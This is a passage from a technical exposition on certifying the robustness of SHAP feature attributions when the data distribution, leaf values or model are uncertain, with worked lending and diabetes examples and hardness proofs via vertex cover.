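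*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) studies neural networks whose weights and activations take only two values. Computing SHAP scores for these networks is hard even with a single hidden layer, but it takes polynomial time if the width is fixed. The running time grows roughly as $R^W$, where $W$ is the width and $R$ is a bound on how many inputs have to agree with a neuron's weights before it switches on. A deep, narrow network can therefore be easier than a shallow, wide one. The paper also shows that many processors working in parallel can compute the scores of decision trees very quickly, which speeds up the computation at each corner but does not reduce the number of corners.

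### Short proofs for the tests

Cifuentes and colleagues consider only models for which a single score is easy to compute, so any remaining difficulty comes from the box of possible distributions. They find that the tests are still hard to compute, even for decision trees.

| Question | Short proof | Complexity for decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Can the score reach a given value $q$? | of "yes": a corner with a score of at least $q$ | NP-complete |
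| Is the input ambiguous? | of "yes": a corner with a positive score and one with a negative score | NP-complete |
| Does the input have a possible zero? | of "yes": a corner with a score of at least 0 and one with a score of at most 0 | NP-complete |
| Does $x$ dominate $y$? | of "no": a corner where $y$ scores higher | coNP-complete |

These proofs are short because a corner is a choice between two ends for each input, and computing one or two scores is enough to check it. Without the vertex theorem, it would not be obvious that short proofs exist.

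Suppose a lender claims that the missing payslip counted more than some other input throughout a box. If the claim is false, a critic can refute it by pointing to a single corner where it fails, which a regulator can check quickly. If the claim is true, there may be no comparably short proof, and the regulator may have to repeat much of the search.

### A graph problem inside a SHAP score

Cifuentes and colleagues show that finding the highest score is hard by translating vertex cover, a known NP-complete problem, into a question about a decision tree. A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are joined in pairs by edges. A vertex cover is a set of nodes that includes at least one end of every edge. The problem is to decide whether a graph has a vertex cover of at most $k$ nodes.

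For a graph with $n$ nodes, the classifier has one input per node, plus a helper input $w$ and the input $x$ whose score we want. The entity is all zeros. The box fixes $p_x$ at 1 and $p_w$ at a small number $\varepsilon$, and lets each node's probability range from 0 to 1. Each corner then represents the set $C$ of nodes whose probability is 0.

The model accepts only two kinds of entity:

- those where $x$ and the two ends of some edge are 1 and everything else is 0;
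- those where $x$ and $w$ are 1 and all the nodes are 0.

The model never accepts when $x$ is 0, so the entity's own value of $x$ can only count against acceptance. Each kind of entity contributes a negative term, so the score is never positive.

We can compute both terms by averaging over $t$ as before. Let $C$ have $\ell$ nodes. In the population shrunk by $t$, the nodes in $C$ are always 0, each of the others is 1 with probability $t$, and $w$ is 1 with probability $\varepsilon t$. The chance that $w$ is 1 and all the nodes are 0 is $\varepsilon t(1-t)^{n-\ell}$, whose average over $t$ is

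$$\frac{\varepsilon}{(n-\ell+1)(n-\ell+2)}.$$

This size term grows with the number of nodes in $C$. An edge contributes nothing if $C$ contains either of its ends, because that node can never be 1. If $C$ contains neither end, the edge lowers the score by at least

$$\frac{2}{n(n+1)(n+2)}.$$

The last step is to choose $\varepsilon$ so that the size term for $k$ nodes equals this minimum penalty, and to set the threshold $q$ at minus that penalty. A cover of at most $k$ nodes then scores at least $q$. The score is below $q$ for a larger cover, because of its size, and for any set that leaves an edge uncovered, because of the penalty. The score can therefore reach $q$ if and only if $k$ nodes are enough to cover the graph.

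Take three nodes in a row, $a$–$b$–$c$, with $k=1$. This gives $\varepsilon=0.4$ and $q=-1/30$, or about −0.033.

| Nodes in $C$ | Uncovered edges | Score of $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | both | −0.147 |
| $a$ alone, or $c$ alone | one | −0.267 |
| $b$ alone | none | −0.033 |
| any two | none | −0.067 |
| all three | none | −0.200 |

Only $b$ reaches the threshold, and $b$ is the only single node that covers both edges. If we add an edge between $a$ and $c$, no single node covers all three edges, and the highest score in the box falls to −0.067.

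The decision tree for this model is small because it needs only one accepting path for each edge and one more for $w$. A fast method for finding the highest SHAP score of a decision tree could therefore be used to solve vertex cover, and every other problem in NP, quickly. The lowest score is just as hard to find, because swapping the model's outputs changes the sign of every score.

The problem would remain hard even if the SHAP polynomial were written out first. Cifuentes and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a multilinear polynomial reaches a given value over a box is NP-complete, even given the full list of its terms. This proof starts from 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". Each condition becomes a product, in this case $(1-a)(1-b)c$, which is 0 if the condition holds and 1 if it fails.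 The negative of the sum of these products reaches 0 exactly when some assignment satisfies every condition.

### From ambiguity to dominance

A similar construction works for possible zeros. Cifuentes and colleagues add extra inputs and some accepted entities with $x=0$. These additions contribute a positive constant that cancels the size term of a cover with exactly $k$ nodes, so such a cover gives $x$ a score of zero. If no set of $k$ nodes covers the graph, the score is negative at every corner and therefore throughout the box.

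A slight change to the constant makes the score positive at a cover of $k$ nodes. The score is still negative at any set that leaves an edge uncovered, so $x$ is ambiguous exactly when a cover of $k$ nodes exists.

The reduction from ambiguity to dominance adds one input that the model ignores, so its score is always 0. If this input does not dominate $x$, then $x$ has a positive score somewhere in the box. Ambiguity also requires a negative score somewhere in the box, which $x$ always has in the models built from graphs. In those models, $x$ is therefore ambiguous exactly when the ignored input does not dominate it, so a fast dominance test could be used to solve vertex cover.

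These are worst-case results about trees built to encode graphs. They show that no method is fast for every tree and every box unless P equals NP, but the tests may be much easier to compute for a tree trained on real data.

### Reducing the search

With $k$ uncertain probabilities there are $2^k$ corners, however many inputs the model has. If computing all the scores at one corner takes a millisecond, 20 uncertain probabilities take about 17 minutes, 30 take 12 days and 40 take 35 years. The analyst can leave out inputs that the model never uses. A tree that tests only 12 of 200 available inputs has at most 4,096 corners to check. The analyst can also leave out the scored input's own probability, because it only scales the score.

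A rough bound can often rule out many corners at once. Suppose we write the difference between two scores as a sum of products of probabilities. We get a lower bound by using the low end of every interval in the positive terms and the high end in the negative terms, even if this gives the same probability two different values. If the bound is zero or more, dominance is certain. Otherwise, we fix one probability at each of its ends in turn and try again on the two smaller boxes, a method optimisation researchers call branch and bound.

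In the bank example where the intervals overlapped, $p_x$ was between 0.4 and 0.5, $p_y$ between 0.1 and 0.9, and $p_z$ between 0.5 and 0.6. The difference was $\tfrac12p_yp_z-\tfrac12p_xp_y$. The rough bound is $0.025-0.225=-0.2$, which is negative and so doesn't show whether $z$ dominates $x$. But the bound is $0.025-0.025=0$ with $p_y$ fixed at 0.1, and $0.225-0.225=0$ with $p_y$ fixed at 0.9. Splitting once on $p_y$ therefore certifies that $z$ dominates $x$, without checking the eight corners separately. In the worst case, this method still checks every corner. It also needs the list of terms, which is manageable for shallow trees because an accepting leaf at depth $d$ adds at most $2^d$ terms to the expected output.

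Random sampling takes even less computation, but it can only refute dominance, not prove it. For one entity in the California data, Cifuentes and colleagues found that median income outscored closeness to the ocean at just 4 of the 256 corners of a box. Someone who tried 50 different corners at random would have a 42% chance of missing all four and might wrongly conclude that closeness to the ocean dominates. With 20 uncertain probabilities, 1,000 random corners without a counterexample give 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of corners, or some 3,000, are counterexamples. A more directed search starts at one corner and switches one probability at a time to the other end of its range whenever this lowers the difference. It may find a counterexample sooner, but it can't prove dominance either, because it can get stuck at a corner that no single switch improves.

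### Zero throughout is easy

For decision trees, checking whether an input's score is zero throughout a box is easy, provided every interval has positive width. As we saw, the score is zero throughout the box exactly when the model ignores the input, so we don't need to search the corners.

We make two copies of the tree, fix $x$ at 0 in one and at 1 in the other, and remove the unreachable branches. The model ignores $x$ if the two copies always give the same decision. We check this by comparing each accepting leaf of one copy with each rejecting leaf of the other. If some entity could reach both, $x$ changes the decision for that entity. In the example with two kinds of loan, the copy for small loans accepts anyone with a payslip and the copy for large loans rejects anyone without a guarantor. An applicant with a payslip and no guarantor reaches both leaves, so the model uses the loan size.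 Even a tree with 1,000 leaves requires at most a million comparisons.

The same comparisons also show whether $x$ can move the output in only one direction. If so, $x$ is not ambiguous in any box.

The earlier check at a single random distribution also works for deterministic and decomposable circuits, which have no leaves to compare. Suppose we choose each probability at random from a million values in its interval and compute the score exactly. If the model uses $x$, the chance that the score is still zero is at most $n$ in a million, or 0.002% for 20 inputs. This follows from the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, a standard result on polynomials. The same check on the difference between two scores shows whether two inputs tie throughout the box.

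## How should the set of plausible distributions be chosen?

A dominance certificate is guaranteed to hold only for distributions in the box. A box that is too small may exclude the real population, but few rankings hold for every distribution in a box that is too large.

### Boxes built from samples

Cifuentes and colleagues used the California Housing data to simulate an analyst who knows the population only from a sample. They removed the incomplete rows and coded closeness to the ocean, the only non-numerical input, as 0 for inland areas and 1 for the other four categories. They trained the decision tree on 70% of the rows and did not let it split groups of fewer than 100 rows. The tree had an accuracy of 80.0%.

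To build a box, they drew five random subsamples of equal size and computed each input's share of 1s in each one. An input's interval is the median of its five shares, plus or minus their standard deviation. They repeated this with subsample sizes from 0.1% to 50% of the data.

For the plotted entity, subsamples of 0.4% (about 80 rows each) were enough to certify that median income and closeness to the ocean were the top two inputs, but not which came first. In the resulting box, income outscored closeness to the ocean at only 4 of the 256 corners. That fraction is not the probability that income ranks first, because counting corners does not measure how likely those populations are. In the same box, house age dominates longitude, latitude and population, although its SHAP interval overlaps each of theirs. With subsamples of 6.4% (about 1,300 rows), the intervals of the top two inputs no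 longer overlapped, and closeness to the ocean was certain to rank first. Longitude and latitude were still hard to separate, with latitude ranked lower at 179 corners.

For some entities, certifying a ranking requires a lot of data. With subsamples of 6.4% of the data, the top three inputs still depended on the distribution for 4 of the 20 entities. At 12.8%, the complete ranking still depended on it for 10 of the 20, even though five subsamples of that size together contain about half of the dataset. A complete ranking of eight inputs is hard to certify because all 28 pairwise comparisons must come out the same way at every corner.

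### The box as a confidence region

Cifuentes and colleagues describe a box as a separate confidence interval for each input's probability, so we can ask how often such a box contains the true distribution.

If the shares in the subsamples are roughly normally distributed, an interval of the median plus or minus one standard deviation contains the true share about 85% to 88% of the time, depending on whether the standard deviation is computed with a divisor of 5 or 4. If the errors for the eight inputs are also independent, all eight intervals contain their true shares only about 27% to 36% of the time. The method is weak because a standard deviation estimated from five numbers is sometimes far too small. Pooling the five subsamples and using the usual formula for a proportion would give 95% intervals of about the same average width.

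Eight independent 95% intervals are all correct only $0.95^8$ of the time, or about 66%. For 95% joint coverage, each interval needs a coverage of $0.95^{1/8}$, or about 99.4%. This calculation no longer applies when inputs are correlated, because their estimated shares come from the same rows and the errors are correlated too. The Bonferroni correction works whether or not the errors are independent, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) recommends it for simultaneous statements about several inputs. It divides the permitted 5% error among the eight intervals, which also gives about 99.4% coverage for each.

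If a box has 95% joint coverage, meaning a 95% chance of containing the true distribution, there is at least a 95% chance that all the rankings and signs certified over it are correct together. However, joint coverage requires intervals that are about 40% wider, or about twice as many rows to keep them at the same width.

Requiring joint coverage can change the verdict. Suppose the bank has a sample of 400 applicants, of whom 45% have flag $x$ and 56% have flag $z$. As we saw, $z$ dominates $x$ for the applicant 000 if $z$ is at least as common as $x$ throughout the box. With separate 95% intervals, $p_x$ is between 0.40 and 0.50 and $p_z$ is between 0.51 and 0.61, so $z$ dominates $x$. For 95% joint coverage of the three flags, each interval needs about 98.3% coverage. The upper end for $p_x$ is then 0.509 and the lower end for $p_z$ is 0.501, so the intervals overlap and the bank can no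 longer certify the ranking.

An analyst who cares about only one comparison can do better by choosing a region to suit it. The order of $z$ and $x$ depends only on $p_z-p_x$, which is 0.11 in the sample, with a 95% interval of about 0.04 to 0.18 if the flags are independent. This interval excludes zero, which is enough to certify the ranking if the analyst chose the comparison before looking at the data.

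Boxes are also conservative because of their shape. With eight intervals of 2.73 standard errors on either side, a corner is $2.73\sqrt8$, or about 7.7, standard errors from the estimate. A 95% confidence ellipsoid, which limits the combined size of the eight errors, extends only 3.9 standard errors in any direction. The vertex theorem puts the extreme scores at the corners, so the test depends on the populations in the box that the data make least plausible. The SHAP interval over the box is roughly twice as wide as over the ellipsoid when the score depends about equally on all eight probabilities, but narrower when it depends on only one. However, an ellipsoid has no corners, so finding its extreme scores would require a numerical search, which can miss them.

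### When inputs are correlated

A larger sample reduces the sampling error in the probabilities, but not any error from assuming that inputs are independent. Cifuentes and colleagues assume independence for the housing data, while acknowledging that there is no reason to expect it to hold.

Let $P$ be any joint distribution of the bank's three flags, and let $P(110)$ be the share of applicants with flags $x$ and $y$ but not $z$. We still consider the applicant 000, and we use the marginal value function, which copies the missing inputs from a random member of the population regardless of the held inputs, as the most widely used version of SHAP does.

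Under this rule, the earlier formulas still hold if we replace each product of probabilities with the share of applicants who have all the flags in question. For example, $p_xp_y$ becomes the share with both $x$ and $y$. The score of $z$ minus that of $x$ is then half the share with $y$ and $z$, minus half the share with $x$ and $y$. Applicants with all three flags count in both shares and cancel, which leaves

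$$\phi_z-\phi_x=\tfrac12\bigl(P(011)-P(110)\bigr).$$

Suppose that 40% of applicants have flags $x$ and $y$ only and the other 60% have flag $z$ only, so that $P(110)=0.4$ and $P(001)=0.6$. Flags $x$ and $y$ each occur in 40% of applications and $z$ in 60%. An analyst who assumes independence computes a score difference of $\tfrac12\times0.4\times(0.6-0.4)=+0.04$ and ranks $z$ above $x$. The true difference is $\tfrac12(0-0.4)=-0.2$. The score of $z$ is zero because no applicant has $z$ together with another flag, so $z$ never changes whether an applicant is approved.

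If the bank collected more data, the box would shrink around the probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. Once it was small enough, the analyst would certify the wrong ranking.

Much weaker correlations can have the same effect. With these probabilities, the ranking reverses whenever the correlation between $x$ and $y$ exceeds that between $y$ and $z$ by more than 1/3, so correlations of 0.2 and −0.2 are enough. If the analyst knows the three probabilities exactly but nothing about how the flags are correlated, the difference can be anywhere from −0.2 to +0.2. The probabilities alone determine the ranking only in more extreme cases. For example, if $p_x=0.2$, $p_y=0.5$ and $p_z=0.95$, at least 45% of applicants have both $y$ and $z$ and at most 20% have both $x$ and $y$, so $z$ outranks $x$ whatever the correlations.

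Cifuentes and colleagues suggest using domain knowledge to introduce dependence, by conditioning a product distribution on a known rule that excludes some combinations of inputs. For instance, if the bank knows that flags $y$ and $z$ never occur together, $P(011)$ is zero, and $x$ scores at least as high as $z$ for any $p_x$, $p_y$ and $p_z$. The vertex theorem remains useful with the marginal value function, because conditioning divides the difference between two scores by the probability that the rule holds, which is positive. The numerator is still multilinear, so its sign at the corners determines dominance.

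### Marginal and conditional value functions

Unlike the marginal value function, the conditional one fills in the missing inputs only from people who match the entity on the inputs that are held fixed. The two give the same values when the inputs are independent. Cifuentes and colleagues use the conditional definition, so anyone who extends their tests to correlated inputs has to decide whether to keep it.

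The choice of set can change the sign of a score. This can happen in the same population when we explain the bank's decision to approve applicant 001, who has only flag $z$.

| Inputs held at the applicant's values | Marginal expected output | Conditional expected output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $x$ alone, or $y$ alone | 1 | 1 |
| $z$ alone | 0.6 | 1 |
| $x$ and $y$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x$ and $z$, or $y$ and $z$ | 0.6 | 1 |
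| all three | 1 | 1 |

With the marginal value function, $x$ and $y$ score about 0.267 each and $z$ scores about −0.133. With the conditional one, all three score about 0.133. Flag $z$ counts against the applicant under the marginal function because an extra flag never helps under the bank's rule. It counts in the applicant's favour under the conditional function because everyone with flag $z$ has no other flags and gets approved.

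Both methods have drawbacks. The marginal calculation again relies on combinations that never occur in the population, since the scores here use the model's outputs for 010, 011 and 111. The conditional calculation avoids this, but it requires knowing how the inputs depend on one another. According to Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, this makes estimation more complex and error-prone. The conditional calculation may also be undefined. For the applicant 000, $y$ cannot be filled in because nobody in this population has both $x=0$ and $z=0$.

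In Gnasso's view, the two methods measure different things and neither is always preferable. The marginal method describes how the model's output changes when one intervenes on an input, and the conditional method describes how much information an input carries about the output. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) make a similar point about importance across a whole population in *Disentangled Feature Importance*. Someone deciding which inputs to collect can reasonably treat information shared by several inputs as redundant, while someone interpreting a model may want to credit every input that carries it.

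The marginal version seems the better choice for a lender who has to explain which inputs its rule counted against an applicant, because a conditional score can credit an input for what it reveals about other inputs. The marginal version also makes the tests much easier to compute. Cifuentes and colleagues point out that conditional SHAP scores are intractable even for trivial classifiers when the inputs follow a naive Bayes distribution, one of the simplest kinds of dependence.

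### Reweighting a background sample

With the marginal value function, an analyst can drop the independence assumption and still test dominance efficiently. The analyst gives each row $r$ in a background sample of $m$ rows a nonnegative weight $w_r$, with the weights adding up to 1. Each choice of weights describes a population, so the set of plausible populations is a set of weight vectors.

The expected output $v(S)$ is the weighted average of the model's outputs when one fills in the missing inputs from each row in turn. It is therefore linear in the weights, and so are the scores:

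$$\phi_i(w)=\sum_{r=1}^m w_r\,\phi_i(r).$$

Here $\phi_i(r)$ is the score of input $i$ in a population made up only of copies of row $r$. Such a population is a product distribution whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, so these scores are easy to compute for decision trees.

Input $x$ dominates $y$ over a set of weights if the minimum of $\sum_r w_r(\phi_x(r)-\phi_y(r))$ over the set is at least zero. If linear inequalities define the set, this minimum can be found with a linear program, which standard software can solve for many thousands of rows. The ambiguity and irrelevancy tests each take two linear programs, one for the lowest score and one for the highest. The same tests are hard over boxes because they involve products of probabilities, which disappear when independence is no longer required.

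In the bank example with the applicant 000, the difference between the scores of $z$ and $x$ is $+\tfrac12$ for a row 011, $-\tfrac12$ for a row 110 and 0 for any other row. Suppose a sample of 200 applicants contains 30 of type 011 (15%) and 12 of type 110 (6%). The analyst suspects that the sample is unrepresentative and lets the share of each type be up to 40% higher or lower than in the sample. In the worst case, 9% of applicants are of type 011 and 8.4% are of type 110, so the average difference is 0.003 and $z$ still dominates $x$. The ranking becomes uncertain when the tolerance exceeds about 43%. At 50%, for example, the shares could be 7.5% and 9%.

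One can add other knowledge to the program as further linear constraints. If a credit bureau publishes the overall share of applicants with flag $y$, one can require the weighted sample to match it. One can also limit the share of applicants from a region or age group, even if the model doesn't use region or age.

Reweighting cannot create combinations missing from the sample. If no one in the sample were of type 110, every set of weights would put $z$ at or above $x$, however common that type was in reality. The analyst can add rows for missing combinations by hand and cap their total weight. With many inputs, a sample contains only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, so the choice of which rows to add matters more.

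The linear formula also shows that a certificate over a box covers some correlated populations. Suppose the bank has several branches, the flags are independent within each branch, and each branch's probabilities lie in the box. The flags can be correlated in the combined population, because a branch may have high rates of several flags. But each marginal score in the combined population is the average of the branches' scores, so a ranking that holds throughout the box also holds for the combined population. The 40% of applicants with flags $x$ and $y$ and the 60% with only $z$ could be two such branches, with probabilities of 1, 1, 0 and 0, 0, 1. Only the box with every probability ranging from 0 to 1 contains both. An analyst who expects such correlation should therefore make each interval wide enough to cover the rates of all the relevant groups, not just the sampling error in the overall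 rate.

### Allowing for a given amount of change

Sometimes the analyst can say how much the population might differ from the sample, but not how. The plausible set is then a ball containing every distribution within total variation distance $\delta$ of a reference distribution $P$. The total variation distance between two distributions is the share of the population one would have to change to turn one into the other.

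In the bank example, the worst change of a given size turns applicants of type 011 into type 110. Changing a share $\delta$ in this way lowers $P(011)$ by $\delta$, raises $P(110)$ by $\delta$, and so lowers the difference between the scores by $\delta$. If $P(011)$ is at least $\delta$, the smallest difference in the ball is

$$\tfrac12\bigl(P(011)-P(110)\bigr)-\delta,$$

and $z$ dominates $x$ exactly when $P(011)-P(110)\ge2\delta$. If $P(011)$ is less than $\delta$, the worst change removes that type entirely and turns other applicants into type 110, so dominance fails. In the sample above, the gap is $0.15-0.06=0.09$, so the ranking survives any change to up to 4.5% of the population.

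For other models and pairs of inputs, one computes the difference between the scores for each possible combination of inputs. The worst change moves people from the combinations where the difference is largest to the combination where it is smallest. With many inputs, finding the combination with the smallest difference can be hard.

General inequalities avoid this search, but they give much more conservative bounds. Lin and colleagues bound how far attributions move when the entity or the model changes. Their main theorems don't cover changes in the distribution, but one intermediate result applies to them. If no expected output $v(S)$ changes by more than $\eta$, no SHAP score changes by more than $2\eta$, because each score is one weighted average of expected outputs minus another.

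A theorem in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) can be used to bound the change in $v(S)$ itself. It covers partial dependence, the average output when some inputs are fixed and the others vary as in the population, which has the same formula as the marginal value function. If the model's outputs lie between $-B$ and $B$, a change of distribution of size $\delta$ changes this average by at most $2B\delta$. With $B=1$, each score changes by at most $4\delta$ and the difference between two scores by at most $8\delta$. These limits halve for outputs between 0 and 1, because subtracting 1/2 from every output leaves the scores unchanged and reduces $B$ to 1/2.

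The sample scores of $z$ and $x$ differ by 0.045. With the general limit of $4\delta$, we can certify the ranking only for changes to 1.1% of the population, compared with 4.5% for the exact calculation. Lin and colleagues say the main limitation of their bounds is that they are conservative. The general limits are useful mainly when two scores are far apart.

Conditional scores can change much more than marginal scores when the data distribution changes slightly. Suppose 99% of applicants have only flag $z$ and the other 1% have no flags. With $z$ held at 0, the conditional expected output is 1. If that 1% had flags $x$ and $y$ instead, the conditional expected output would fall to 0, while the marginal expected output would fall only from 1 to 0.99. The theorem of Baniecki and colleagues has a conditional version, but its limit depends on the distance between the conditional distributions,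 which is as large as possible in this example.

Gnasso bounds the error that a wrong model of the dependence between inputs causes in conditional scores of each input's importance across the population. The bound is proportional to the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the assumed dependence is from the true one. It goes to zero as the assumed dependence approaches the true one, but it is very loose. For a model with outputs between 0 and 1 and two normally distributed inputs with a correlation of only 0.1, treating the inputs as independent gives a bound of about 0.4 on the error in one input's importance. The importances of all the inputs together can't exceed 0.25, the largest possible variance of the output.

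Another way to measure change is a kernel distance, which compares smoothed versions of two samples. It is more informative than total variation distance for continuous data, because two such samples usually have no row in common and are then at the greatest possible total variation distance, however similar their rows are. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, bound the change in the marginal value function by the model's largest output times a kernel distance. The bound needs a further condition, such as inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, because two distributions spread thinly over a wide range can have a small kernel distance even if they don't overlap. Baniecki and colleagues also found that background rows chosen to match the full dataset often gave the same accuracy as random rows while needing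 only a half to a third as many model evaluations.

We still have to choose $\delta$. A total variation ball is a poor way to allow for sampling error, because $\delta$ must bound the error in the share of every possible group of applicants at once. The bank example has 8 types of applicant and therefore 256 groups of types. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a sample average, we need about 2,100 rows to justify a $\delta$ of 0.045 with 95% confidence. A confidence interval for $P(011)-P(110)$ alone would exclude zero with about 100 rows. With eight binary inputs there are 256 types, and the same method needs about 36,000 rows for a $\delta$ of 0.05, which is more than the housing dataset contains.

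The ball is better suited to an expected change in the population, for which the analyst may have a direct estimate. Suppose the bank is about to open a branch that will bring in 6% of its applicants, and it knows nothing about these new applicants. They could change the population by up to 6% in total variation, and the ranking of $z$ above $x$ is guaranteed only for changes of up to 4.5%. But the bank also knows that the existing applicants will keep their current mix and make up the other 94%. In the worst case every new applicant is of type 110, and the difference between the scores is $0.94\times0.045-0.5\times0.06$, or about 0.012. The ranking therefore holds, as it would for a new branch with up to about 8% of all applicants.

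## What if the model or the sample is uncertain as well?

A certificate covers only the uncertainty that the analyst varies. The bank's certificates allow for different populations, but they apply to only one finished model and require its scores to be exact. A ranking that holds for every distribution in a box can therefore still change if the model changes or its scores are inexact.

The model is uncertain when several models fit the bank's data about equally well, since they may still give the same applicant different scores. The data sample is another source of uncertainty, because the same training procedure would have produced a different tree from other applicants' records. The SHAP scores may also be inexact. For many models they take too long to compute exactly, so the software uses a Monte Carlo estimate, which averages over random draws, and two runs can rank the same applicant's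 inputs differently.

Which kind of uncertainty matters depends on what the scores are for. A lender who has to explain a rejection needs reasons that hold for the model that rejected the applicant, not for other models it might have used. A researcher who uses a model to find out which genes matter in a disease needs results that would still hold with a new sample and a new model.

### Unlabelled cases in the leaves of a tree

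Zhu and colleagues keep a tree's structure and the background distribution fixed and vary the values in its leaves. Their trees output a probability rather than 0 or 1. If a leaf holds $N$ training cases, of which $n$ belong to the class of interest, its value is $n/N$. If $m$ more cases of unknown class arrive in the leaf, its value lies between $n/(N+m)$, when none of them belongs to the class, and $(n+m)/(N+m)$, when all of them do. For a leaf where 20 of 50 cases belong to the class, two such cases change the value from 0.40 to between 0.385 and 0.423, but for a leaf with 2 of 5, the range is 0.29 to 0.57.

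The user chooses only the total number $s$ of these virtual cases. The worst-case version of the method then considers every way of spreading them over the leaves. This is feasible because the SHAP score is linear in the leaf values:

$$\phi_i=\sum_\ell a_{i\ell}\,w_\ell .$$

Here $w_\ell$ is the value of leaf $\ell$. The coefficient $a_{i\ell}$ is the Shapley value that input $i$ would have if the payoff were the probability of reaching that leaf. It depends on the tree's structure, the background distribution and the case being explained, all of which stay fixed.

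To find the lowest possible score, we take the low end of a leaf's range where the coefficient is positive and the high end where it is negative. Placing $m$ virtual cases in a leaf then lowers the score by

$$\alpha_\ell\,\frac{m}{N_\ell+m},\qquad \alpha_\ell=\begin{cases}a_{i\ell}\,w_\ell & \text{if } a_{i\ell}\ge 0,\\ |a_{i\ell}|\,(1-w_\ell) & \text{if } a_{i\ell}<0.\end{cases}$$

Each additional virtual case in a leaf lowers the score by less than the one before and doesn't affect the other leaves. A greedy method therefore finds the exact lowest score by placing the virtual cases one at a time, each in the leaf where it lowers the score most. In the paper's example, the leaves hold 60, 50, 30 and 50 cases and have $\alpha$ values of 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.50. Of six virtual cases, the method puts three in the first leaf, none in the second, one in the third and two in the fourth, which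 lowers the score by 0.0575. The same procedure with the signs reversed gives the highest score. For a tree with 1,000 leaves and $s=2$, either calculation takes only a few thousand steps.

A second version places the virtual cases at random, for example in proportion to the size of each leaf, and averages the resulting interval endpoints. In the same example, the average reduction is 0.0558. The averaged interval is never wider than the worst-case one, but some placements can give a score outside the averaged interval.

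Random forests, which average many trees, are harder to analyze. Each case reaches one leaf in every tree, and some combinations of leaves are impossible. Zhu and colleagues ignore this restriction and pick the worst leaf in each tree separately. The resulting intervals may be too wide, so the method can fail to certify a true ranking, but any ranking it does certify holds.

### Comparing two inputs under the same leaf values

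The lowest score of one input and the highest score of another may come from different leaf values, just as they came from different populations in the bank example. Zhu and colleagues therefore define a pairwise margin, $\phi_i-\phi_j$. This margin is also linear in the leaf values, with coefficients $a_{i\ell}-a_{j\ell}$, and the greedy method finds its lowest value.

A small example shows what the margin adds. Suppose a lender's tree estimates the chance of repayment and has three leaves. Of 100 past applicants without flag $x$, 60 repaid. Of 100 with flag $x$ but not flag $y$, 56 repaid, and of 8 with both flags, 2 did. The lender now uses the tree in a population where half of all applicants have each flag, independently. Write $A$, $B$ and $C$ for the three leaf values in that order. For an applicant with neither flag,

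$$\phi_x=\tfrac12A-\tfrac38B-\tfrac18C,\qquad \phi_y=\tfrac18B-\tfrac18C,$$

so $x$ scores about 0.059 and $y$ about 0.039. With two virtual cases, the interval for $x$ runs from 0.040 to 0.065 and that for $y$ from 0.020 to 0.045. They overlap, mostly because the leaf with only 8 cases is so uncertain. But $C$ has the same coefficient in both scores and cancels, which leaves $\phi_x-\phi_y=\tfrac12(A-B)$. The worst placement puts both virtual cases in the first leaf as people who did not repay, and the difference is then $\tfrac12(60/102-56/100)$, or about 0.014. Input $x$ therefore outranks $y$ wherever the virtual cases fall.

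Comparing intervals also counts the virtual cases twice. The low end for one input uses all $s$ of them, and the high end for the other uses all $s$ again, perhaps in different leaves. In the margin, both inputs must share the same $s$ cases.

We can let the population vary at the same time. For any fixed leaf values, the margin is multilinear in the inputs' probabilities, so it is lowest at a corner of the box. An analyst can run the greedy method at every corner and keep the lowest result, which is the minimum over all distributions and placements. In the lender's example, the margin for general probabilities is $p_x(A-B)$. If $p_x$ lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the lowest value is $0.3\times0.028$, or about 0.008, and $x$ still outranks $y$. The number of corners still doubles with each uncertain probability, but allowing for uncertain leaf values adds little computation at each corner.

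### Two patients and two checks

Zhu and colleagues leave a detailed study of margins to future work. In their experiments, they certify a ranking only when the features' intervals do not overlap, so the results below are more conservative than necessary.

They trained a tree to predict diabetes from eight clinical variables with a test accuracy of 0.76, and examined two patients with $s=2$. The intervals here are for the score magnitudes.

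| Patient | Input | Direction | Magnitude | Worst-case interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, predicted non-diabetic | glucose | against diabetes | 0.137 | 0.133 to 0.141 |
| 1 | BMI | against | 0.130 | 0.122 to 0.135 |
| 1 | age | against | 0.059 | 0.053 to 0.073 |
| 2, predicted diabetic | glucose | for diabetes | 0.357 | 0.334 to 0.365 |
| 2 | family history | for | 0.108 | 0.099 to 0.114 |
| 2 | BMI | against | 0.093 | 0.084 to 0.095 |

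For the first patient, glucose and BMI are certified as the top two, but their order is unresolved because their intervals overlap. The overlap runs only from 0.133 to 0.135, so the margin might well have put glucose first. The averaged intervals don't overlap, at 0.135 to 0.138 for glucose and 0.128 to 0.131 for BMI, but they don't certify the order for every placement. For the second patient, glucose is certain to come first, and family history stays just ahead of BMI.

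These patients are examples, and the paper doesn't report what share of top sets hold across the dataset. It does suggest using that share to choose $s$, by increasing $s$ until too few top sets hold. Otherwise $s$ is hard to interpret. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation of 1 or 2 from the statistical theory behind the method, but that recommendation is about how strong prior beliefs should be, not how many cases an explanation should tolerate.

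They first checked whether the intervals reflect how much the scores vary when the model is retrained. They retrained each model on 100 bootstrap samples, drawn with replacement from the training data, and recorded the range of each input's score. For each test case, they then ranked the inputs by interval width and by bootstrap range and compared the two rankings. Across four datasets, the average rank correlation was 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees and 0.80 to 0.92 for forests.

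This correlation supports using the intervals as a low-compute guide to which scores are least stable, but it does not show that the retrained scores fall inside them. The intervals are computed with each tree's questions fixed, whereas retraining can change those questions, which may be why the correlation is weaker for single trees. Inputs with large scores also have more room to vary on either measure, which would produce some correlation by itself.

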